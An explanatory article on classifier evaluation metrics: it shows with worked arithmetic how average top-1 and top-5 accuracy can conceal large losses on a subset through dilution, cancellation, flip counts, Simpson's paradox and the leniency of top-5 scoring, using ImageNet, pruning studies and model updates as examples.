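# How Average Top-1 and Top-5 Accuracy Can Hide Large Losses on a Subset of Test Examples

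## What top-1, top-5 and per-class accuracy measure

A classifier is a program that gives each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually summarize its quality by its accuracy, which is the share of examples it labels correctly in a test set whose correct labels are already known. Accuracy is an average over those examples, and developers rely on it when they decide whether a new version of a model should replace the old one. But two versions with nearly the same accuracy can be right about different examples, so the new version may be much worse for someone whose examples are mostly of one kind.

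The nature platform iNaturalist, for example, uses an image model to suggest the species in users' photographs of wild plants and animals. It replaces the model regularly, and iNaturalist (2026) announced an update on 20 May with more than 1,300 new taxa (species and other units of classification). In *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, iNaturalist staff wrote that average accuracy seemed to stay about the same from month to month, and that they would expect less than 2% variation between training runs because each run samples different photographs. But in a user forum thread titled *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so*, one participant asked for plots that would reveal a sudden bias in one group of species better than aggregate numbers do.

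The staff and the users could both be right, since a model can keep its average accuracy and get worse at birds. The model may also be no worse at birds, and people may just have noticed its new mistakes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, imagined a "new and improved" program for managing a photo collection and pointed out that every new mistake on an old photo feels like a step backward, even if the average number of errors has gone down. Complaints alone can't show which has happened, so we also need each model's accuracy on birds and a photo-by-photo comparison of the two models.

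### Scores, ranks and top-k accuracy

A neural-network classifier computes more than a single label. For an input $x$ it computes a score for every one of the $K$ labels on its list. A last step, the softmax function, usually turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{z_m}}$$

Softmax keeps the labels in the same order, so ranking them by $z_j$ or by $p_j$ gives the same result. The model's prediction is the label with the highest score.

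Each test example also has a reference label, the one that the makers of the test set treat as right. Write $y_i$ for the reference label of example $i$ and $s_j(x_i)$ for the model's score for label $j$ on that example. The rank of the reference label is one plus the number of labels that score higher:

$$r_i = 1 + \#\{\, j : s_j(x_i) > s_{y_i}(x_i) \,\}$$

Suppose a photograph has the reference label "rock crab", and the model gives 0.41 to "fiddler crab", 0.33 to "rock crab" and less to every other label. One label scores higher than the reference label, so $r = 2$.

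Top-$k$ accuracy is the share of the $N$ test examples on which the reference label has rank $k$ or better:

$$\text{top-}k \text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\, r_i \le k \,]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Top-1 accuracy, or simply "accuracy", is the share of examples with $r = 1$. Top-5 accuracy is the share with $r \leq 5$. For a test set of five photographs with ranks 1, 1, 2, 4 and 9, top-1 accuracy is 40% and top-5 accuracy is 80%.

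Top-5 accuracy is never lower than top-1 accuracy, because an example with rank 1 also has a rank of at most 5. It is more lenient when there are fewer labels. A model that ordered its labels at random would reach a top-5 accuracy of 0.5% with a thousand labels and 50% with ten, and with five labels or fewer every model scores 100%. Neither measure depends on how far apart the scores are, so the crab photograph above is a top-1 error whether "fiddler crab" leads by a small margin or a large one.

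Many papers report error rates, which are accuracies subtracted from 100%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) allows an algorithm up to five labels per image, because an image with one reference label may show several objects. The error for an image is 0 if any of them matches the reference label and 1 if none does. The average error over all images is one minus top-5 accuracy.

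### Accuracy on one class

Per-class accuracy is top-1 accuracy on the examples of a single class. If $N_j$ test examples have the reference label $j$, then

$$A_j = \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = j} \mathbf{1}[\, r_i = 1 \,]$$

Several papers call per-class accuracy "class recall". Ghobrial, Budgett and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics for DNNs Compression*, define recall as true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. For the class "rock crab", the true positives are the rock crabs that the model labels correctly, and the false negatives are the rock crabs that it labels as something else. Together they make up all the rock crabs in the test set, so recall equals per-class accuracy.

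Accuracy on rock crabs does not depend on how the model labels fiddler crabs. If a model started labeling every crab a rock crab, its accuracy on rock crabs would be perfect, and the errors would lower only its accuracy on fiddler crabs. An improvement in one class is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on similar classes.

There are two ways to combine the per-class figures into one. Ordinary top-1 accuracy weights each class by its size:

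$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{N_j}{N} A_j$$

The alternative is to give every class the same weight, $\frac{1}{K} \sum_j A_j$, however many examples it has. Suppose a test set has 900 examples of one class and 100 of another, and a model gets 95% of the first and 50% of the second right. Its accuracy is 90.5% averaged over examples but 72.5% averaged over classes. The 90.5% figure is a fair estimate for a user whose inputs have the same nine-to-one ratio, but it is too high for a user whose inputs are mostly of the second class.

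When all $K$ classes have the same number of test examples, $N_j / N = 1/K$, so overall accuracy equals mean per-class accuracy. Switching from one to the other then cannot reveal a weak class, which is visible only in the accuracies of the individual classes.

### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CelebA

The best-known test set in image classification is balanced in this way. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and Russakovsky and colleagues used part of it for an annual competition with 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. Since 2012 the competition's data have consisted of about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Each image has exactly one reference label.

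The organisers withheld the labels of the official test images, so researchers commonly measure accuracy on the validation set. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), for example, reports most of its experiments that way. In ImageNet results, "test set" therefore often means the 50,000 validation images. Each image accounts for 0.002 percentage points of overall accuracy and two percentage points of its class's accuracy.

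Studies often use two smaller image sets alongside ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 10,000 test images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a task with two classes, blond and not blond, and a test set of about 20,000 images. Top-5 accuracy has no meaning for this task because there are only two classes.

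### Two models on the same examples

Some developers change models because they want a better one, and others because they have to. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how vendors of commercial language models retire them on published schedules, so customers must move to the successor or lose access. Users can also notice a change in a setting. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool after internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the reduced effort, and users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent.

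Another reason to change a model is to make it smaller or faster, and research on hidden losses repeatedly examines two techniques for this. Pruning sets a fraction of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to zero, so that they no longer contribute to its output. At 90% pruning, at most one weight in ten is nonzero. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which typically cuts the space on disk to about a quarter. Hooker and colleagues asked whether such compression reduces accuracy equally across all classes.

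Whatever the change was, the most informative comparison runs both models on the same test examples and sorts the examples into four cells:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | both right ($d$) | negative flips ($b$) |
| **Old model wrong** | positive flips ($c$) | both wrong ($a$) |

A negative flip is an example that goes from right to wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The letters come from *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), which takes its approach from a statistical test that McNemar published in 1947. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors test the same patients before and after a treatment.

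Both accuracies follow from the cells. The old model's accuracy is $(b + d)/N$ and the new model's is $(c + d)/N$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the net change:

$$\text{net change} = \frac{c - b}{N}$$

The examples that both models get right cancel out. Kübler and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a positive number means a loss. The flip rate is the share of examples in the two flip cells, $(b + c)/N$.

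The cells cannot be calculated from the two accuracies. Xu and Wu give the example of a net gain of two percentage points in which 100 items improve and 80 get worse, which implies a test of 1,000 items. If the old model is right on 700 of them and the new one on 720, the cells could be 620 both right, 80 negative flips, 100 positive flips and 200 both wrong. They could also be 700 both right, no negative flips, 20 positive flips and 280 both wrong. The accuracies are 70% and 72% in both cases, but the flip rate is 18% in the first and 2% in the second. A customer with software built on the old model would have 80 new failures in the first case and none in the second.

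Papers use the term "negative flip rate" for two different fractions, so anyone comparing rates across papers has to check the denominator. Yan and colleagues divide the negative flips by all examples, $b/N$, which gives 8% in the first case above. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the examples that the old model got right, $b/(b + d)$, which gives 11.4% for the same 80 items. The second fraction more directly measures what a user wants to know, which is how much of what used to work has stopped working. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, report its complement, $d/(b + d)$, as a compatibility score, which is 88.6% here.

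The table uses only whether each model got each example right, so it also works for language models that write out their answers. Sheng and Lu match the chosen option on multiple-choice questions, compare the final number or expression in mathematics, and run unit tests on generated code. Written answers don't come with a ranking of all possible answers, so top-5 accuracy has no direct counterpart for them. The table also doesn't record changes from one wrong answer to another. If the old model called a rock crab a fiddler crab and the new one calls it a lobster, the photograph stays in the "both wrong" cell.

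One can make the same table for any part of the test set, such as a single class or a group of patients. A subset is hard for the old model if many of its examples are in the bottom row. This is easily confused with the change having made the subset worse, which means that the subset has more negative flips than positive ones. An example in the bottom row cannot become a negative flip, because the old model already got it wrong.

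iNaturalist's *New computer vision model v2.12 with 1,983 new taxa* reports an average accuracy of 89.1% for the new model, with figures in the 60s for Africa and in the 90s for Europe and North America. The low figure for Africa is evidence that the region is hard for the model, but not that the update reduced accuracy there. Judging the update's effect requires a comparison with version 2.11, which the post gives for each group.

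Bansal and colleagues describe the opposite situation in an invented example. A doctor works for a year with a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital, and learns that its advice on elderly patients is trustworthy. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The old system was usually right about these patients, so their examples were mostly in the top row, and the update moved some of them from the left-hand cell to the right-hand one. The doctor kept trusting the advice because she had seen only the old system's record.

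## How an average stays flat while a subset loses

Bansal and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital system whose new version is more accurate overall, at 98% instead of 95%, but less accurate on elderly patients. Suppose that 20% of the patients are elderly and that the old version is 95% accurate on both elderly and other patients. If accuracy falls to 90% on elderly patients and rises to 100% on the rest, the new version's overall accuracy is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 100 = 98%.

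The same sum works for any subset. Let $p$ be the subset's share of the test examples, $A_S$ the accuracy on the subset and $A_R$ the accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is the weighted average $p A_S + (1-p) A_R$, both before and after the change to the model. On a fixed test set $p$ stays the same, so subtracting the old average from the new one gives

$$\text{net change} = p \, \Delta_S + (1 - p) \, \Delta_R$$

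where $\Delta_S$ is the change in accuracy on the subset and $\Delta_R$ the change on the rest. There are two ways for the net change to stay near zero when $\Delta_S$ is a large loss. The subset may be so small that its loss hardly moves the average (dilution), or gains on the other examples may make up for the loss (cancellation).

### Dilution

A single ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so $p = 0.001$. If a model's accuracy on rock crabs falls from 80% to zero and nothing else changes, the model gets 40 more images wrong and its overall accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points. A paper that rounds to one decimal place would show a drop of at most 0.1 points.

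Whether an average hides a loss depends mainly on the size of the subset. In one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the same collapse would lower average accuracy by 8 points, which anyone would notice. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models that stand in for survey respondents, where accuracy over a full sample is a weighted average dominated by the largest groups.

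One yardstick for a drop of 0.08 points is the sampling error of an accuracy figure, meaning how far it typically lies from the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar images. For a model with 77% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.19 \text{ points}$$

The loss of an entire class is less than half of that.

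This measure is too coarse when both models label the same images, because an unusually easy or hard set of images affects both. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), a study of replacing one search system with another, gives the variance for this paired case. Its formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{(f - g^2)/N}$ for the net change, where $f$ is the flip rate and $g$ is the net change. If the 40 rock crabs are the only images whose result changes, the standard error is about 0.013 points, and the drop is six times as large. If 8% of all images flip, the standard error is about 0.13 points, and the drop is again well within the noise. A flip rate of 8% is not high, since Yan and colleagues found more disagreement than that between two training runs of the same network.

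### Cancellation

Now suppose that ten ImageNet classes fall from 80% to 20%. The model loses 30 images in each class, or 300 in all, and overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points. That is more than three times the sampling error of a single accuracy figure, so dilution would probably not be enough to hide it. But the average doesn't move at all if accuracy on the other 990 classes rises by

$$\Delta_R = -\frac{p}{1-p} \, \Delta_S = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 60 \approx 0.61 \text{ points}$$

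Those 990 classes have 49,500 images, and the model needs to get only 300 more of them right. One more correct image in about three out of ten classes would be enough, and someone checking the improved classes one by one would hardly notice the change.

The gain needed on the other examples to keep the average flat grows quickly with the size of the subset. Offsetting a 60-point loss takes a gain of 6.7 points on the rest of the test set if the subset is a tenth of it, and 60 points if the subset is half. A small gain on most inputs can therefore offset a large loss on a small subset, but not on a large one.

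Kutzner and colleagues describe a more drastic kind of cancellation, in which a synthetic survey sample reproduces a population's average answer but is wrong about every group in it. This can happen because estimates that are too high for some groups offset estimates that are too low for others. Wrong labels can't offset each other in this way, so a model with 100% accuracy is right on every subset. Only changes in accuracy can cancel, because they can be positive or negative.

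Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an exact cancellation, although they compared two methods rather than two versions of one model. Both methods try to find the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. One is the language model GPT-4.1, and the other is a simple classifier that reads the words of one step at a time. Each is right on 82 of 163 failed runs:

| | Planted errors (108 runs) | Natural failures (55 runs) | All 163 runs |
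|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier right | 71 | 11 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 right | 52 | 30 | 82 |

The classifier gets 19 more runs right than the other method where someone planted the error, and 19 fewer where the agent failed on its own. Both methods are right on only 36 runs. A developer who replaced one with the other would see accuracy stay at 50.3% while 46 runs went from right to wrong and another 46 went from wrong to right.

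A gain and a loss can also have a single cause. Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, studied models that predict what type of utterance comes next in a conversation, such as a question or a statement. They deliberately included labeled passages from the test conversations in the training data. A model that copies the label of the preceding utterance will then do better when the type repeats and worse when it changes. They scored a simple classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right type, though the identity holds for any score averaged over examples. In recordings of meetings, where the type repeats 23% of the time, the score rose by 0.226 on the repeats and fell by 0.015 on the rest. The overall change was 0.232 × 0.226 − 0.768 × 0.015, or about +0.041. In two other collections of dialogues, where the type repeats only 10% to 14% of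 the time, including the test passages lowered the average.

An average can even rise while a subset loses. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25, a search method based on matching keywords, with newer neural methods and counted the questions for which each method found a relevant passage. On a set of 3,452 questions, one replacement raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten from 1,600 to 2,959. It succeeded on 1,422 questions where BM25 had failed and failed on 63 where BM25 had succeeded. When only the top passage counted, another replacement succeeded on 708 more questions than BM25 overall but failed on 37.5% of those that BM25 had handled correctly.

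### Averaging over classes does not help

Averaging accuracy over classes instead of examples gives every class the same weight, so large classes can't outweigh small ones. This changes nothing on a balanced test set like ImageNet's, but it reduces dilution on an unbalanced one. In the earlier test set, 900 examples belong to one class, with 95% accuracy, and 100 to another, with 50%. If accuracy on the small class falls to 45%, the average over examples drops by 0.5 points and the average over classes drops by 2.5.

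But suppose that accuracy on the large class also rises to 100%. The average over classes is then (100 + 45)/2 = 72.5%, the same as before, while the average over examples has risen from 90.5% to 94.5%. The identity applies to both averages, but in the average over classes, $p$ is the subset's share of the classes, not of the examples. A gain in one class still offsets a loss in another, and other weights would only change how large the gain has to be.

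A subset may also contain some of the examples from each of many classes. For instance, photographs from Africa show many species, and within each species the photographs from other continents can dilute or cancel a loss on the African ones. Even a full list of per-class accuracies could then look normal.

### How much a flat score permits

If we know only that a model was 77% accurate both before and after a change, up to 23% of the test set could have gone from right to wrong while another 23% went from wrong to right. The negative flips can't exceed 23% because they must be among the examples that the new model gets wrong.

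The flip rate narrows this down. With flip rate $f$ and net change $g$, the negative flips make up $(f - g)/2$ of all examples. If 8% of the examples flip and the net change is zero, 4% went from right to wrong. Suppose that all of these are in a subset with 5% of the examples and that none of the positive flips are. Accuracy on that subset has then fallen by 0.04/0.05, or 80 points. In general,

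$$\text{loss on a subset with share } p \;\le\; \frac{f - g}{2p}$$

and of course no subset can lose more than the accuracy it had. The bound is useful for large subsets: at a flip rate of 8% and no net change, half of the test set can't have lost more than 8 points. It rules out nothing for a subset with 4% of the examples or fewer, which on ImageNet could be any 40 classes.

Flip rates of this size are normal. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. Yan and colleagues assumed that half of these differences were negative flips, or 5.2% of the images. They also trained a smaller network twice, and the error rate rose from 30.24% to 30.29%, with 6.44% negative flips. The second network got 3,220 images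 wrong that the first had got right, and 3,195 right that the first had got wrong, a net loss of 25 images.

3,220 images would fill 64 ImageNet classes, but it's unlikely that 64 classes collapsed. A different random start gives no obvious reason for the losses to fall on particular classes, so they are probably scattered widely, with gains close by. (They are also fewer than chance would produce. If the two networks made their errors independently, about 21% of the images would be negative flips.)

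Other changes give more reason to expect a concentrated loss. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that adding classes to a model reduces the margin between neighboring classes. If so, an update like iNaturalist's should reduce accuracy most on the old species that look like the new ones. The flip rate can't show whether this has happened, because it is the same whether the flips are spread across many species or concentrated in a few.

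A small net change can also come with many negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to language models, reports more negative flips when the old and new models were closer in performance. The formula $(f - g)/2$ explains at least part of this, since for a given flip rate $f$, a smaller gain $g$ means more of the flips are negative.

### Failures that a change leaves in place

Flips and net changes both measure what changed, so neither can detect a failure that was present both before and after. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with three constructed cases of 100 test items each. Each item has a score between 0 and 1 before and after some alteration. The score could be the share of repeated attempts at a question that a language model gets right.

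| Case | What happens to the 100 items | Net change | Average movement per item | Items that fail badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No item moves | 0 | 0 | none specified |
| B | 50 items rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | none specified |
| C | No item moves | 0 | 0 | 10, both before and after |

In Case B, improvements and deteriorations cancel. Each averages 0.10 over all 100 items, so the net change is zero. Reporting the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, is enough to tell B from A. Reynolds cites an experiment with a similar pattern, in which irrelevant text was added to benchmark questions. Over 32 comparisons, the median net change was 0.0068, while the median change per item, regardless of direction, was 0.0678, about ten times as much. The comparisons shared questions and related models, so they are much weaker evidence than 32 independent comparisons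 would be.

Case C is harder to detect. Ten of its items have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after the alteration. Because their loss doesn't change, every measure of change is the same as in case A, including measures restricted to the items that got worse the most. In the four-cell table of right and wrong answers, such items are in the "both wrong" cell, which contributes to neither the net change nor the flip rate.

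An evaluator can't identify these items from the average score either. If ten of the 100 items each lose 0.80, the average falls by 0.08, just as it would if all 100 items each lost 0.08. To find the ten items, the evaluator has to look at performance item by item or subset by subset.

### When the mix of test examples changes

So far both models have run on the same examples. If the test set changes along with the model, the average can rise even though every group gets worse:

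| | Accuracy on group 1 | Accuracy on group 2 | Mix of groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 50% | 50 to 50 | 70% |
| After | 88% | 48% | 80 to 20 | 80% |

Both groups have lost two points, but the average has gained ten because the mix of examples changed. Moving 30% of the examples from a group with 50% accuracy to one with 90% adds 0.3 × 40 = 12 points, and the two-point loss in both groups reduces the gain to ten.

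Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It is a known hazard in other fields too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* gives the example of tests for race and gender discrimination. Another philosophical paper, also titled *Simpson's Paradox*, attributes the reversal to skewed weights and notes that using constant denominators counters it.

On a fixed test set, the weights stay constant, so the net change is $p \, \Delta_S + (1-p) \, \Delta_R$. If both changes are negative, the net change is also negative, and the same is true for any number of groups. So if the average is flat or rising despite a large loss on a subset, either the subset is small or other examples improved.

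A developer who compares last month's accuracy on last month's photographs with this month's accuracy on this month's photographs has no such guarantee. The simplest solution is to run both models on one set. Where that isn't possible, the developer can weight the groups to a common mix. Amini and colleagues needed such weights because, in their tests of language models, they chose 300 utterances that repeat the previous type and 450 that don't, to have enough of each. Repeats were therefore 40% of the sample, but their true share in one of the collections is 13.5%. An unweighted average would have given repeats about three times their proper weight for that collection, so the researchers weighted the two kinds by their true shares.

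Even on a fixed test set, the average depends on the mix of examples its makers chose. In the benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, 66.3% of the failures are planted errors. The most accurate method, a classifier trained on a language model's internal states, beats the runner-up, DeepSeek V4 Pro, only if planted errors make up more than 63.0% of the failures. A developer whose agents fail without anyone planting errors would do better with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found 54.5% of the natural failures, compared with 30.9% for the classifier.

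## What top-5 accuracy leaves out

Any average can hide a loss on a subset through dilution or cancellation, but measuring the subset by itself will normally reveal the loss. Top-5 accuracy may hide it even then, because a prediction counts as correct whether the reference label ranks first or fifth. A model can therefore stop ranking the reference label first on most of a subset while the subset's top-5 accuracy stays the same.

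### Why ImageNet allowed five guesses

The ImageNet competition accepted up to five guesses per image because its organisers could afford to label only one object in each. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph labeled "strawberry" that also shows an apple. An algorithm can't determine from the photograph which of the two the label names.

The labeled object often isn't the obvious one to name. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that ImageNet's creators searched the web for the name of a class, then asked annotators only whether each image contained that object, without telling them what the other classes were. Tsipras and colleagues had new annotators examine 10,000 of the validation images. They found objects from more than one class in 2,156 images, and in 650 of those, most annotators picked a main object other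 than the labeled one.

At first the organisers also computed top-1 error and a hierarchical error, in which mistaking one dog breed for another counts as a smaller error than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the competition entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used top-5 error alone. But some of those entries were very far apart, with errors in 2010 ranging from 28.2% to 78.7%. When models are similar in quality, their order can change from one measure to another. Tsipras and colleagues list MobileNet-v2 ahead of VGG-16 on top-1 accuracy (71.88% against 71.59%) but behind it on top-5 accuracy (90.29% against 90.38%). Two measures that agree about every model's overall quality may also disagree about a subset of the test examples.

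### Sorting the examples by rank

Suppose we sort $N$ test images by the rank of the reference label. Let $F$ be the number of images on which it comes first, $M$ the number on which it comes second to fifth, and $L$ the number on which it comes sixth or lower. Then

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad \text{top-5 accuracy} = \frac{F + M}{N} = 1 - \frac{L}{N}$$

Top-5 accuracy depends only on $L$, so an image affects it only when its reference label crosses the line between fifth and sixth place:

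| Reference label moves | Effect on top-1 accuracy | Effect on top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| from 1st to 4th | falls | none |
| from 2nd to 5th | none | none |
| from 4th to 7th | none | falls |
| from 1st to 9th | falls | falls |
| from 7th to 300th | none | none |

Suppose that, in a subset of 1,000 images, a model ranks the correct label first for 700 ($F$), second to fifth for 200 ($M$), and lower for 100 ($L$). After a change to the model, $F$ is 200, $M$ is 700 and $L$ is still 100. Top-1 accuracy on the subset falls from 70% to 20%, while top-5 accuracy stays at 90%. Someone who relies on the model's first answer now gets a wrong answer for 80% of these images, up from 30%.

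Now let the subset be part of a test set of 50,000 images, and suppose the change also helps elsewhere. On 600 of the other images, the reference label moves from sixth or lower to first:

| | First | Second to fifth | Sixth or lower | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset, before | 700 | 200 | 100 | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Subset, after | 200 | 700 | 100 | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Other images, before | 37,300 | 8,300 | 3,400 | 76.1% | 93.1% |
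| Other images, after | 37,900 | 8,300 | 2,800 | 77.3% | 94.3% |
| All images, before | 38,000 | 8,500 | 3,500 | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| All images, after | 38,100 | 9,000 | 2,900 | 76.2% | 94.2% |

Overall top-1 accuracy rises by 0.2 points and top-5 accuracy by 1.2. Without the gains on other examples, overall top-1 accuracy would have fallen by one point, which is large compared with its sampling error, and top-5 accuracy would have stayed at 93%.

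Even slight damage to a model can cause this kind of shift. If a model used to score "rock crab" slightly above "fiddler crab" on photographs of rock crabs, and now scores it slightly below, the correct label drops from first place to second on all those photographs.

Reciprocal rank is more sensitive to such moves. It gives an example a score of 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) uses it alongside top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy, with a score of zero below fifth place. If all the right answers ranked second to fifth were in second place, the average for our subset would fall from 0.80 to 0.55. Gains on other images could still cancel this loss in the overall average.

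### Scores near 100%, and tests with few classes

Top-5 accuracy is often so high that it reveals little. Hooker and colleagues report a top-5 accuracy of 99.8% on CIFAR-10 at every level of pruning, while top-1 accuracy fell from 94.53% without pruning to 94.14% at 90% pruning. At 99.8%, the reference label ranked sixth or lower on only about 20 of the 10,000 test images.

Top-5 accuracy on CIFAR-10 can fall from near 100%, but only if the right label drops behind at least five of the other nine classes on some examples. With six classes, the right label would have to come last, and with five or fewer, as in CelebA, top-5 accuracy is always 100%, so it is meaningless.

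ImageNet has enough classes to avoid this problem, but there the measure has become more lenient as models have improved. The accuracies that Tsipras and colleagues list are enough to work out what share of each model's top-1 errors had the reference label in second to fifth place:

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Share of top-1 errors with the label second to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
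| AlexNet | 56.52% | 79.07% | 52% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 92.86% | 70% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.58% | 97.00% | 81% |

Top-5 accuracy thus counts about half of AlexNet's mistakes as correct, but four fifths of EfficientNet-B7's.

These high scores also come partly from matching incorrect labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. EfficientNet-B7's five guesses miss the original label on only 3% of the images, so one of its guesses must have matched an incorrect label on at least 9% of all the images.

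### Near misses on hard images

Hooker and colleagues give both measures for a set of difficult images. They call them Pruning Identified Exemplars (PIEs), meaning images whose most frequent prediction differs between a set of pruned models and a set of unpruned ones. The accuracies below are those of unpruned models on ImageNet, and the last column is the difference between them:

| Images | Top-1 | Top-5 | Label second to fifth |
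|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 76.75% | 93.35% | 16.6% |
| PIEs found at 90% pruning | 39.81% | 78.90% | 39.1% |
| PIEs found at 30% pruning | 26.21% | 69.30% | 43.1% |

On the PIEs found at 90% pruning, top-1 accuracy is 37 points lower than on all images, but top-5 accuracy is only 14 points lower. The top-5 figures alone would make these images seem much less unusual than they are. On the PIEs found at 30% pruning, the unpruned models ranked the right label second to fifth more often than first.

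These scores came from unpruned models, so they are not evidence that pruning made anything worse. They show that the images were already hard and that the unpruned models often ranked the correct label near the top. On most of the PIEs, the unpruned models' first answer was wrong, so pruning could not have turned it from right to wrong. The low scores also result partly from how the researchers selected the images. If two sets of models favor different labels for an image, at least one set must favor a wrong one.

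### When top-5 accuracy shows more of the loss

Top-5 accuracy can also be the more revealing measure. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs that its makers chose because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong. Hooker and colleagues tested pruned and unpruned models on it:

| | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0.89% | 7.56% |
| 90% pruning | 0.36% | 4.47% |
| Loss in percentage points | 0.53 | 3.09 |
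| Loss in images | about 40 | about 232 |

Top-1 accuracy was already so low that it could not fall by many percentage points. It lost about 60% of its starting value, compared with 41% for top-5 accuracy, but that 60% represents only about 40 photographs.

Top-5 accuracy can also fall more than top-1 accuracy when top-1 accuracy is well above zero. Hooker and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet photographs with artificial defects. On images with impulse noise, 90% pruning lowered top-1 accuracy by 16.9 points, from 42.2% to 25.3%, and top-5 accuracy by 20.0 points, from 63.2% to 43.1%. Top-5 accuracy also fell more with Gaussian noise and shot noise. Top-1 accuracy fell more with the other nine defects they list, which include fog, blur and changes in brightness. On the noisy images, many of the right labels apparently fell out of the top five, so the loss in top-5 accuracy depends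 on how far the labels fall as well as how many of them do.

Incorrect labels can't explain the very low scores on ImageNet-A. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) estimates that 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), which is close to its figure of 11.1% for ImageNet. Other collections of hard images may have far more wrong labels. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the ImageNet validation images that every one of 66 classifiers got wrong. A low score on such a subset is weak evidence about the models, and an apparent loss could even be an improvement if the old model matched wrong labels and the new one doesn't.

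### Is the leniency justified?

Ghobrial and colleagues defend top-$k$ accuracy for tasks with many similar classes, where a right answer among the first three can still be helpful. This seems correct for a product that shows a person $k$ suggestions to choose from. It is a poor reason to use top-5 accuracy for software that acts on the first answer.

A shortlist's accuracy also needs to be checked for each class. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) reports a top-1 accuracy of 26.6% and a top-3 accuracy of 53.1% for a system that suggests diagnoses, and proposes using it to draw up shortlists. But the best model's recall for systemic vasculitis is zero, so it ranked the disease first for none of the 38 patients who had it. It may still have ranked the disease second or third for many of them. The overall top-3 accuracy doesn't show how often the shortlist included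 the disease for these patients, which a doctor using it would need to know.

*Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) repeats the organisers' original argument, calling top-5 accuracy necessary on ImageNet because one image can have several plausible labels. Tsipras and colleagues tested how often this explains why the extra guesses help. They took the images on which a model's first answer was not the reference label but one of its next four was, and checked whether the first answer and the reference label were two different objects that annotators had found in the picture. For the more recent models, this was true in only about 20% of cases.

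Tsipras and colleagues conclude that top-5 accuracy may hide errors on images of single objects. Not all of these are real errors, since some ImageNet labels are wrong and some classes mean almost the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". But finding out which labels are acceptable for each image, and counting only those as correct, would be a better solution than allowing five guesses on every image.

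### Multi-label accuracy and the ReaL labels

Multi-label accuracy is the share of images on which the model's top prediction matches any of the labels that human annotators judged correct. Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was at least 10 points lower on images with several objects, and that the gap almost disappeared when they used multi-label accuracy.

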